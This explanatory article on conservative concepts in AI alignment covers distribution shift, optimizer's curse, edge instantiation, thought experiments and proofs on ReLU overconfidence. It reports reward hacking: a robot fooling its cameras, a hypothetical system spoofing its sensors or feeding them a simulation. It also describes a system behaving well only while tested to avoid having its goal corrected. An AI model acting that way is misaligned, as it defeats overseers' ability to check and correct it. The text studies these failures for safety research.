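# Keeping AI systems within the range of their training data: learned concepts, extrapolation and caution

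## Training data, learned concepts and what lies beyond them

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples never cover every case, and in the remaining cases the program's behaviour depends on how it happens to generalize. This worries researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system that searches for the best available option tends to choose one unlike any of its examples, where its measure of "best" is least reliable. In 2016, some of these researchers proposed addressing this by teaching the system narrow concepts and having it make plans that resemble plans people have already approved.

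### Seven numbers and four rules

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where alignment researchers wrote in the mid-2010s, begins with a guessing game. One person thinks of a kind of number, and another asks whether particular numbers fit. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28.

This game illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Each number together with its answer is a training example, positive or negative. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into kinds, and its learned concept is the rule it infers from the examples for deciding what counts as an instance. The article does not give the source of the questions, so suppose that a machine drew whole numbers from 1 to 30 with equal probability. The probabilities of drawing each number make up the training distribution. Its support is the set of inputs that can be drawn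 from it, here the whole numbers from 1 to 30. The number 7 is in the support even though it never came up. The number 31 is outside the support, so it is out-of-distribution (OOD), the term for inputs that are impossible or very unlikely under the training distribution.

Arbital offers four rules for the game, and they disagree as soon as the questions go past the original seven.

| Rule | Instances from 1 to 30 | Is 9 one? | Is 21 one? | Is 31 one? |
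|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | No | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

All four give the right answer on all seven examples. The other twenty-three numbers between 1 and 30 could each go either way, so more than eight million ways of sorting the thirty numbers fit the examples. Most of them are silly. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which uses a similar game, points out that the single example 16 fits "odds but also 16" as well as it fits the square numbers. The examples don't support the judgement that such a rule is silly, which comes from the person judging.

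More questions would help up to a point. Asking about 9 separates the odd numbers from the primes, and asking about 21 shows whether the odd numbers stop at 19. But questions from this machine can never separate "all odd numbers" from "odd numbers up to 30", because the two rules agree on every number it can draw and first differ at 31.

Choosing the simplest rule that fits the training data is also unsafe, because it may not be the rule the user intended. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a set of photographs in which the camouflaged tanks all appear on sunny days and the empty forests on cloudy ones. The user wants the system to learn "tanks", but "sunny days" fits the photographs equally well, and "brighter pixels" is simpler than either.

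### Why prefer a narrow rule?

A conservative concept, in Arbital's sense, is a simple rule that covers the positive examples while admitting as few other things as possible. The two middle rows of the table fit this definition. "All odd numbers" is simple but too broad, and "only these four" is narrow but lists the examples instead of giving a simple rule.

A statistical argument for narrowness, which psychologists call the size principle, comes from a number game that Tenenbaum described in 1999. If the positive examples are picked at random from inside a concept with *n* members, any particular sequence of four has probability (1/*n*)⁴. There are ten primes and fifteen odd numbers up to 30, so the sequence 3, 5, 13, 19 is about 5 times likelier if the concept is "primes" than if it is "odd numbers". It is about 39 times likelier again if the concept is "only these four". On size alone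 the list would win, so Bayesian models of the game also give each rule a prior probability, a weight it carries before any examples arrive, which can favour simple rules over lists.

The argument does not apply to Arbital's version, where the positive examples came as answers to questions. Every rule that fits the seven answers predicts them perfectly, however broad it is, so the case for a narrow rule has to rest on the harm that mistakes could do. A commenter on the article argued roughly that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the system should stay very close to the positive ones. Other readers took the proposal for an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives, meaning things it wrongly admits. That reading seems hasty, because "all odd numbers" wrongly admits none of the seven examples, so a penalty that counts only mistakes on those examples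 would not rule it out, however heavy the penalty was.

Experiments can test how narrowly a learner generalizes by default. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people's answers on 255 sets of examples with those of o1-mini, a small OpenAI language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Given a single number, people spread their guesses between nearby numbers and rules such as multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had received (the "only these" rule). With two or three examples, o1-mini moved to mathematical rules. The study did not especially support the size principle as an account of how people generalize, since a Bayesian model without it matched their answers slightly better than the standard version did (an average divergence of 0.33 against 0.36, where zero would be a perfect match).

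### Shift and extrapolation

If the machine is replaced with one that draws numbers from 1 to 1,000, the person's concept stays the same, but the classifier receives inputs that its training never included. Any such difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The correct answers can also change, if the person starts to mean something else by "yes". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the correct answers semantic shift. It counts test data as OOD whenever its distribution differs at all from the training distribution. That usage is broader than the one above, which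 applies to single inputs.

The difference matters because a shift can stay within the support, as when a machine begins to favour the numbers from 20 to 30. Extrapolation is prediction outside the support, and Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) state in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that it is impossible without added assumptions. Physicists can measure gravity in a laboratory and then work out the energy needed for a rocket launch because they trust the laws that connect the two. A drug trial on adults gives much weaker grounds for a prediction about infants because nobody fully understands the mechanism.

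A built-in assumption can let a model extrapolate correctly beyond its training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a model that learned a sine wave from points between −π and π. The model follows the wave closely in that range and drifts away from it on both sides. A model with the built-in assumption that the pattern repeats could have continued the wave correctly from the same points, because they cover one full cycle, but it could not have learned from those points alone that the pattern repeats.

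Pfister and Bühlmann work with a weaker assumption, that the curve behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside. If its slope within the data ranges from 0 to 2, then three units past the last data point the curve must lie between 0 and 6 above its last value. At six units the band is twice as wide. *Engression* (2023) defines the uncertainty of extrapolation more generally, as the worst disagreement between two functions that agree perfectly within the support. For "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers up to 30" that disagreement is total at every odd number from 31 upward. (With photographs or text, where an input has thousands of dimensions, researchers also disagree about what being "inside" the data means.)

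### Receiving inputs and choosing them

A classifier may learn "all odd numbers" when the person meant "odd numbers up to 30". If its inputs come from a machine that draws numbers from 1 to 30, it will never make a mistake as long as the machine keeps to that range, and no test on the machine's numbers will reveal the difference.

A planner is a system that searches for the action, plan or design that scores best under some objective. When asked for the largest instance of the concept "odd numbers from 3 to 19", it returns 19, which is one of the training examples. The concept "all odd numbers" has no largest instance, so the search continues to larger numbers until something stops it. Arbital's example of an instance far from the training examples is 9⁹⁹⁹, which has 954 digits. The planner's search causes this distribution shift, even though the machine that supplied the training examples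 has not changed.

Something like this has happened to a real robot, according to a comment under Arbital's list of open subproblems, which recounts a conversation with the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to bring about whatever it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but positioned it so that it looked to the cameras as though it was in the slot. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem. The story is second-hand, but it shows the difference between recognizing success and acting to bring it about. The recognizer may have been good at judging the scenes in its training, but the robot created a different kind of scene.

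### Why the top score is so often a mistake

A planner runs into the errors in its score far more often than they occur among its options. *Goodhart's Curse*, another article from the same circle, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the planner's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of about $100. The errors average zero in both groups. Yet the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad options about nine times in ten, because some of the large errors are upward and the planner picks the option with the highest estimate.

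Making the badly estimated options rare does not help much. Suppose that 990 of a thousand options are ordinary and ten are strange, with the same values and errors as before.

| How the option comes up | Chance that it is strange | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | $9.70 |
| By highest estimate | about 99% | about −$19.60 |

If these options were chosen at random, the classifier would be given a strange one once in a hundred times. The planner chooses a strange one almost every time, so it does worse than random choice would.

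The result depends on the errors being unequal. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the simpler case where every estimate is equally noisy. With three options all truly worth zero and errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect disappointment. With thirty options the gap is about 2, by a textbook calculation that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. Disappointment is the only harm in this case, since no other option would have been better. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges a related point, that when a proxy (a score that stands in for what people want) and the real goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the highest proxy is still the best strategy. Picking the highest score does damage when the errors are largest on options that are also bad. Errors are likely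 to be large wherever examples are scarce, but whether the options there are also bad depends on the case.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation, with the least reliable estimates shrunk most. Suppose the planner expects true values to scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $20. The best of the ten strange options typically has an estimate of about $134, which shrinks to about $5. The best ordinary option's estimate, about $16.50, barely changes, so the planner now picks that option. This works only because the planner knows which estimates are noisy, and *Goodhart's Curse* objects that a wide enough search will find the places where that knowledge is wrong.

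### "The edge of the graph"

The phrase comes from the article with the number game, which was online by 19 March 2016, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) disputed it in a comment. The article suggests that a system might avoid extreme solutions by staying near "the center of what's already been positively classified" rather than going to "the edge of the graph". It never defines the graph, but the natural reading is a plot of every possible option, with the approved examples clustered somewhere in the middle and the strangest options at the edge.

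Its companion piece, *Edge instantiation*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a search would move toward the edge because, on many problems, the best-scoring solution lies at an extreme of the space of solutions. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Arbital's better-known examples, an AI told to produce smiling faces and one told to make a burrito, illustrate the same point.

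A planner using a conservative concept still goes to the concept's edge. Asked for the largest odd number from 3 to 19, it picks 19, the boundary of the rule. But because the rule is narrow, that boundary is next to an example that somebody has checked.

Whether this would work in a capable system depends on how wrong learned scores become outside their training data, and on whether the system can tell when it is outside that data. The evidence began with thought experiments and now includes proofs about particular kinds of network and learning rule, controlled tests on classifiers, planners and language models, and records of how deployed systems behaved in conditions nobody had prepared them for.

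## Thought experiments about optimizing a learned concept

The tiny smiling faces in the alignment literature began as a reply to a real proposal. When Bill Hibbard was first thinking about how to give AI systems good goals, he suggested making people smile. A system could learn to recognize smiles from pictures, and the hope was that producing smiles would mean making people happy. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would instead fill all the space it could reach with molecular smiley faces.

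The goal is to maximize the number of smiles, whatever their size. A fixed amount of matter can make eight times as many faces if each is half as wide, and a billion times as many if each is a thousandth as wide. A system pursuing this goal therefore shrinks the faces as far as physics allows, even without malice or a garbled instruction.

The shrinking faces illustrate a tendency that Yudkowsky credits to Stuart Russell, for features left out of an objective to end up at extreme values. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote only that this will "often" happen. A variable with no connection to the objective could end up anywhere. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when it competes with the objective for something scarce, as the size of the faces competes with their number. Suppose a workshop has ten hours to divide between making screwdrivers and checking them, and its score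 counts only the screwdrivers made. The highest-scoring plan spends all ten hours making screwdrivers and none checking them.

*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a theorem of linear programming. When the score is linear and the possible solutions form a region with straight edges, a best solution lies at one of the region's corners, which are its extreme points. The page adds that many practical problems are similar enough for the result to carry over. It does not carry over to many others. For example, a cook who maximizes the taste of a soup does not add as much salt as possible, because too much salt lowers the taste score. The danger comes from features that the score leaves out, and a score learned from examples leaves out any feature that did not vary among them.

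### Screwdrivers and burritos

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine people giving a system detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The people want a new and fairly average one. The simplest description of a screwdriver may well include tiny ones, which may be cheaper and easier to make. The narrowest description includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and under it the system could make nothing, because it cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan.

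The obvious methods all have trouble producing a screwdriver. One is to train a classifier and build whatever object it most confidently labels a screwdriver. But the classifier's negative examples are ordinary objects, whereas a search for high confidence turns up strange near-screwdrivers that the training set hardly covers. Researchers can label some of these and retrain, but the networks of the time kept making new mistakes of the same sort, and people may not know how to label a very strange object. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from human behaviour, also tends to find a simple boundary and then optimize far past it.

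Another method trains two networks against each other, one to make objects and the other to distinguish them from the real examples. The second network can be too sensitive to small differences, so if the workshop lacks the exact shades of paint on the original handles, it will reject every screwdriver the first network could make. Taylor and colleagues also considered compressing each example to its important features and matching only those, but the compressing network might itself miss some important features.

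In Arbital's burrito problem, a mistake can kill someone. A system sees five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is real and safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't need to exclude poison, since none of the ten examples contained any. If someone added a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, the system might learn to avoid botulinum but still allow ricin. After a similar example with ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine.

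With a narrow concept, people would only need to supply good burritos, instead of thinking of every way a burrito could be deadly. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a rule such as "a tortilla around these few kinds of filling, and nothing else" excludes all three poisons without naming any of them.

How well the narrow rule works depends on what counts as close to the examples. A sixth burrito has to differ from the first five, so the rule must allow some difference. Well under a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill, so a poisoned copy of the first burrito is much closer to the examples, measured by weight of ingredients, than a harmless burrito with a little more rice. The rule is safe only if it uses a description of burritos in which a trace of toxin is a large difference, and five examples do not supply that description. The two other parts of Arbital's proposal both give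 the system information beyond the burrito's ingredients.

### Causes and plans

A narrow concept of burrito *images* would not exclude poisoned burritos, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce the same photograph. Arbital instead calls for a concept of the causes of the system's sense data, meaning the objects in the world that produced the pictures.

Taylor and colleagues tried to work out how a machine might learn such a concept. Their system has to put a sandwich in a room, and it has a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. It could bring a sandwich (call this state A). It could also put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button (state B). All the readings are the same. Suppose the system has once observed a state G in which there certainly was a sandwich. It can then score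 any state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

where φ is a function that summarizes a state in a short list of numbers. The score is highest when S resembles G in those numbers, so everything depends on φ. If the system chooses φ so that it helps to predict *future* observations, A and B come apart, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

This approach fails for a third state, C, in which the system has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a simulation that shows a sandwich from every angle, forever. No future observation can distinguish C from A. One suggested fix is to let φ change only slowly over time. Just before plugging in the simulation, the system could still look at the empty table, so that earlier state is far from A. If it is 10 units away and φ can move only 1 unit per step, then C is at least 9 units from A.

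However, limiting each step does not limit the total change, so after ten steps inside the simulation φ could have moved all the way to A. Taylor and colleagues offered the suggestion as a direction for research and wrote that it needed more work. The robot described above, which held its block in front of the slot, was a mild version of state B, and its designers seem to have fixed the problem by adding one sensor. Taylor and colleagues expected that more elaborate sensors would stop fixing such problems once systems became highly capable.

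The other part is conservative planning. A system that plans conservatively would make a burrito by buying ingredients at a shop and cooking them, because people usually make burritos that way, rather than by building nanomachines to assemble one. In another of Arbital's examples, a system watches human players run around inside a video game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. It could fly, but it plans to stay on the ground as the players did. Conservative planning helps with the trace of toxin because a burrito from an ordinary kitchen is unlikely to contain botulinum, whether or not the system can represent "poisonous".

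A system that uses only ordinary methods can still do terrible things. When Arbital applies the whole proposal to the smile-maximizer, the resulting system produces smiles on real human heads, gives people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones, and breeds more humans through pregnancy. This is closer to the intended goal than molecular faces, as the article says, but it is not very reassuring. The article presents conservatism as one of several components of a safe system.

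Sometimes the unusual plan is better. Synthesizing the burrito, for instance, might have fewer side effects than any other method. The system could then flag the unusual step and show it to a person before acting. A later post, *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, describes the same behaviour in a human assistant called Ahmed. When Ahmed is confused or torn between two considerations, his employer would like him to do only what is clearly good in every respect or, better still, to stop and ask.

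Asking a person about a flagged step helps only if the person can judge it. Taylor and colleagues discuss a program that writes novels and may be able to plagiarize one more easily than its human reader can detect the plagiarism. A flagged step in a nanotechnology plan would be harder to check than a novel.

### Three ways for the best option to be a bad one

The proposal was meant to prevent three failures that alignment researchers had already named.

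*Edge instantiation* is the drift toward the edge described above, which ends in a very strange instance of what people asked for, or in no instance at all. Yudkowsky uses a sorcerer's apprentice to show how hard it is to prevent. A system told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score keeps rising with the amount of water. When a new rule forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to do the moving. When a new score gives full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more, it still keeps refilling the cauldron, because that raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Letting it settle for any plan that is at least 99.9% certain to succeed doesn't rule out the flood, because flooding the workplace also meets that threshold.

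Each of these patches removes one bad region, but the search can still find another. A conservative system would instead start from a small approved region and stay there.

In an *unforeseen maximum*, the designer sees that the highest-scoring option they can think of is good, but overlooks a bad option that scores higher. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* takes its example from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing its sense data. Finding a pattern lets a system store the same observations in less space, and he expected this goal to lead to science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky pointed out that the system could score much higher by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random and then suddenly compress to almost nothing, over and over.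 A reader of the article asked whether this was the same problem as edge instantiation. The two overlap, but an unforeseen maximum is defined by what the designer failed to imagine, and the overlooked option need not be extreme.

A *context disaster* occurs when a system works well in development but does harm once it becomes more capable. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing to drawing from a barrel, which supports statistical guarantees about that barrel but not about a different one. A weak system that maximizes smiles can get them only by doing its job well. With a robot body it could tickle people, and with more knowledge it could give them heroin. Its goal stays the same, but its best option changes as it gains new ones. A conservative system might keep using the kinds of plan that people approved early on, even as new kinds became available.

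The article also describes a version in which this would help much less. A system that can predict its programmers' reactions may avoid the heroin during testing because they would correct its goal if it didn't. Its good record would then result from the testing, and a rule to stay close to that record would restrain it only if the rule governed its choices from the start.

### The most probable burrito

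Paul Christiano's first objection, in a comment of 16 March 2016, was that a more natural method might make the system equally cautious. He proposed that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most *likely* to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing (Christiano, 2016).

For example, suppose the system gives 50% probability to "anything that looks like a burrito", 30% to "a tortilla with an edible filling" and 20% to "a tortilla with one of the fillings in the five examples".

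| Object | Probability that it is a burrito |
|---|---|
| Plaster model of a burrito | 50% |
| Tortilla with an unfamiliar edible filling | 80% |
| Tortilla with a familiar filling | 100% |

The system makes the ordinary burrito, and nobody had to tell it to be conservative. Its uncertainty about the word did the work.

Yudkowsky replied that the most probable burrito may itself be strange. If the negative examples were stale and the positive ones fresh, the system might remove every trace of staleness, or even make something fresher than any real burrito. It would stop only if one of its hypotheses were that a burrito can be too fresh. Or it might learn a model of how people recognize burritos and find an object whose appearance makes them suddenly and completely certain that it is one. In the table above, a plaster model loses only because two of the three hypotheses exclude it. If all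 three allowed botulinum, the poisoned burrito would tie with the safe one at 100%.

Yudkowsky allowed that the idea might amount to conservatism in practice if the set of hypotheses was imaginative enough. But he thought that building in narrowness directly might be easier for systems not far beyond human ability.

Three days later Christiano turned to the question of who decides what counts as a burrito. In one case, people hope that the system extends "burrito" from the examples as they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. In the other, a burrito is defined as whatever some judging process would accept given enough time, and people can actually run that process. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a learner rewarded by such a judge has a strong incentive to produce things that fit it. The learner would become cautious on its own, and researchers would need to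 design conservative concepts only to understand what it was doing.

Yudkowsky found both halves puzzling. He thought generalizing from sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would have to know about every poison that people could discover with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that nobody could tamper with and that would catch every unknown poison.

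Christiano answered that it depends on how powerful the judge must be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge looks hard to build, but he thought the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judges, though he wasn't sure. Since the judge would evaluate perhaps 1% of the burritos, it could spend 50 times as much computation on each one as the producer did, and judging would still take only half as much computation in total as producing. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

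The arithmetic is sound for frequent mistakes, because the judge will check the learner's work often enough for it to unlearn them. It is less reassuring about rare mistakes, since a single poisoned burrito would have a 99% chance of being served unchecked. Christiano's argument against separate work on conservatism is strong if a good judge exists, but the burrito problem was written for situations where no one has such a judge.

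### Loopholes in "conservative"

Arbital raises a worry of its own that may be more serious. If people rely on conservatism to restrain a powerful search, the search will also look for loopholes in the definition of "conservative". Even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous instances, and a system that looks for the most extreme permitted instance may find them.

The article considers treating an option as exceptional if it is the *only* conservative one with some special property being searched for. But every option the system picks has at least one special property, which is that the system picked it. More basically, Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether concepts which are "neither maximally small nor maximally simple" form a natural kind, meaning a category with a real unity rather than a label for whatever people find reasonable. A commenter on the Arbital article predicted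 that machine learning researchers would treat the proposal as a form of ambiguity detection, or of "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system either answers correctly or asks.

A later sketch from the same community gave "narrow" a definite meaning. An ordinary classifier for cats and dogs divides all possible images between the two, including images of static. The sketch adds "unknown" as a default answer and trains the classifier to minimize

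error on the examples + complexity of the rule + a penalty that grows with *V*,

where *V* is the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any known category. Take images of two pixels, each with 256 shades, which makes 65,536 possible images. The rule "cat if the first pixel is in the darker half" claims 50% of them. A rule that accepts a band of 32 shades for each pixel claims 1,024 images, or about 1.6%. If both fit the examples, the penalty favours the second. The complexity term stops the classifier from shrinking its claim to a contorted region around the individual examples. When more examples arrive just outside the band, the cost of getting them wrong forces it to widen.

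This penalty applies even in regions with no examples, where the burrito problem arises, whereas a heavy penalty on false positives does not. But *V* is hard to compute. One can count the claimed inputs exactly for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. Real photographs given to a neural network have far too many possible variations to count, and random sampling produces only static. The sketch, which includes no experiments, proposes measuring volume in a compressed space, where a second network summarizes each image in a short list of numbers. The computation required still grows exponentially with the length of the list. Volume also has the same weakness as weight of ingredients, since a tiny region can still contain the poisoned burrito.

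### Extending concepts instead of narrowing them

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who worked on AI safety at Oxford and then co-founded Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he argues by contrast that people will never have perfect training data, so a safe system must be able to extend its concepts well to new situations. He calls this concept extrapolation. It addresses "model splintering", in which features that always occurred together no longer do.

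*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients, even though the patients would be up and about the next day.

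A conservative concept of "death" that required all the old signs together would correctly exclude a patient in surgery. But the same concept would be a poor safeguard for an AI whose job is to prevent deaths, because it would also exclude someone whose brain had been destroyed while a machine kept the heart beating. It is therefore cautious to use a narrow concept for things the system should *make* and a broad one for things it should avoid. The burrito and screwdriver examples don't show this difference because both are things to make.

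In Armstrong's method, the system produces several candidate meanings for its reward when it notices that a correlation has broken. In his toy example, pictures of smiling people carry the word "happy" and pictures of unsmiling people carry the word "sad". A system rewarded for "happy" pictures could later learn to change the text. It should then recognize that the reward might have been for the faces or for the words. The system can use unlabelled data to help identify which candidates are worth considering. If it finds many unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them, the face and the word are evidently separate features.

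When nobody can say which candidate reading is right, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 1,000 on the first reading and 1 on the second, while another scores 50 on both. Adding raw scores favours the first plan by 1,001 to 100. Adding natural logarithms favours the second by about 7.8 to 6.9, because it does reasonably well on both readings.

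Filan objected that some interpretations of the data are directly opposed. A person might want their bank balance to be high forever, or high until some date and low afterwards, and data from before that date can't distinguish the two. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such a reversal unless the person's behaviour gives some evidence of it. He agreed that conservative combination fails for strictly antagonistic values, and called it a placeholder for a fuller method. He also said that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, and that experiments would be needed to find out how hard it is.

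Armstrong also wants caution where readings of the concept conflict, so the two camps are closer than they first appear. But he doubts that a system can stay in situations where the readings agree, because the world changes and a powerful system changes it further.

### When people's own concepts run out

Both camps assume that people mean something that the examples don't fully specify. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned this in a 2018 essay on Slate Star Codex, "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life". He begins with grip strength and arm strength, which are closely correlated, though the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. The same is true of measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotion, and African countries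 on how meaningful people find their lives.

Alexander argues that people learn "happiness" from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. Several rules fit these examples, so two people may have learned different ones without noticing, because they agree on 99.9% of the questions they ever meet. Moral systems also agree in everyday life, where nearly all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But he writes that, taken to an extreme, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality would have everyone singing hymns forever in giant jewelled cubes.

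Alexander admits that his metaphor breaks down here. If two kinds of strength have a correlation of 0.9 and follow a joint normal distribution, someone four standard deviations above average in one is still, on average, 3.6 above in the other. The moral extremes are much further apart than that, since each looks abominable by the other's standards. He prefers a San Francisco Bay Area train map as a metaphor, where several lines share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the region.

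*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that nobody can survey all the ways to live a life, so anyone can choose points for the diagram that support their story. It redraws the diagrams to show meaning and positive emotion in conflict, citing wartime memories and a chief executive's account of stress as evidence. The complaint about the diagrams is fair, though the anecdotes are no more systematic. The reply does not challenge the country rankings, which are enough to show that different measures of happiness can put different countries first.

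If Alexander is right, asking a person has limits that a better explanation or a stronger judge would not remove. A person asked to judge a flagged step far beyond ordinary life may have no settled view for the system to discover. This is a reason to stay where people's concepts still agree, as several of Alexander's readers concluded. Another reader replied that this is good advice for anyone without the power to reshape the world, but that a being with that power would have to choose. A very capable AI might be in that position, or might put its users there.

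### What a thought experiment can settle

A single imagined case can refute a guarantee. Schmidhuber's claim about compression was about what would score highest, so the encryption device refutes it even if no one builds it, because it would score higher than art. Likewise, no experiment could change the fact that the ten burrito examples leave the question of poison open.

These thought experiments don't show how often such failures happen. The molecular faces appear only if the learned concept of a smile includes them, the system is able to make them, and its search reaches them before something else. A real network trained on photographs of people might give a molecular face a very low score. Yudkowsky described edge instantiation as a hypothesized problem. The remedies are just as uncertain, because "close to the examples" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which differences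 count and how a given learner behaves as they grow. Mathematicians have worked out that behavior exactly for some simple kinds of neural network.

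## Proofs about neural networks far from their training data

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Most of the proofs concern the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a total *t* into max(0, *t*), leaving positive totals unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. This function is simple enough for mathematicians to work out what a network built from it does at any distance from its training data.

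### Straight pieces that run on for ever

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

*f*(*x*) = 2·max(0, *x* − 1) − max(0, *x* − 2).

Below *x* = 1, both units output zero and the graph is flat. At *x* = 1, one unit switches on and the slope becomes 2. At *x* = 2, the other switches on and the slope falls to 1. No units are left to switch, so the graph is a straight line from there on. A bigger network has more switching points, but still finitely many, so its graph also ends in a straight line on each side.

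When a network has several inputs, each unit in the first layer switches across a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Between those boundaries, the totals in the next layer are linear functions of the input, so that layer's boundaries are flat there too. Together the boundaries divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the output is linear within each one.

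In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the outermost regions extend infinitely far. Their proof follows a ray outward from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning they have no dents, so a ray that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

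### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier network computes a score called a logit for each class, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the confidence in the leading class depends only on the gap between the logits and equals 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). For example, the gap in an outermost region might be 0.3*x* − 1.

| *x* | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
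| 5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 14 | above 99.999% |

If the training data stopped at 5, the network's output goes from a mild preference to near certainty across a range that contains no training data.

Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in general. As almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100%. The exceptions lie in the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. The theorem's one condition is that no region gives two classes logits with identical slopes. In an experiment with images of random noise, the typical factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5, for a network trained on handwritten digits, to 28, for one trained on house numbers. Training for low confidence on noise raised the factor, to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network, but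 did not remove the effect.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't remove the overconfidence either. If the constant is 10, the confidence at *x* = 50 falls to 80%, but it is back above 99.999% at *x* = 500.

Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that did not meet their condition. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports a partial exception. It tracked the confidence of several networks outward along 100 paths. Most reached full confidence, including some that started with low confidence. But one network, designed to have low confidence on unfamiliar images, kept its confidence low. Every unit in its last hidden layer had switched off along the paths checked, so all the slopes were zero.

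Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. They score an input by its closeness to stored examples, and each example's contribution shrinks as e^(−γ*r*²), where *r* is the distance and γ sets how quickly it shrinks. Far from every example, all the scores are near zero, so the network gives the classes about equal probability. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be to guarantee this. With ten classes, γ = 1 and a total difference of at most 10 between any two classes' weights, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest example.

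So only some network designs are overconfident far from their training data. The RBF network provides the caution that the conservative-concept proposal requires, though a burrito with a trace of toxin would still be very close to the network's stored examples.

A Bayesian network averages the predictions of many plausible settings of its weights, which is a less complete fix for overconfidence. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the network's confidence in a two-class problem levels off below 100% far from the training data, but not necessarily at 50%.

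### How soon the line begins

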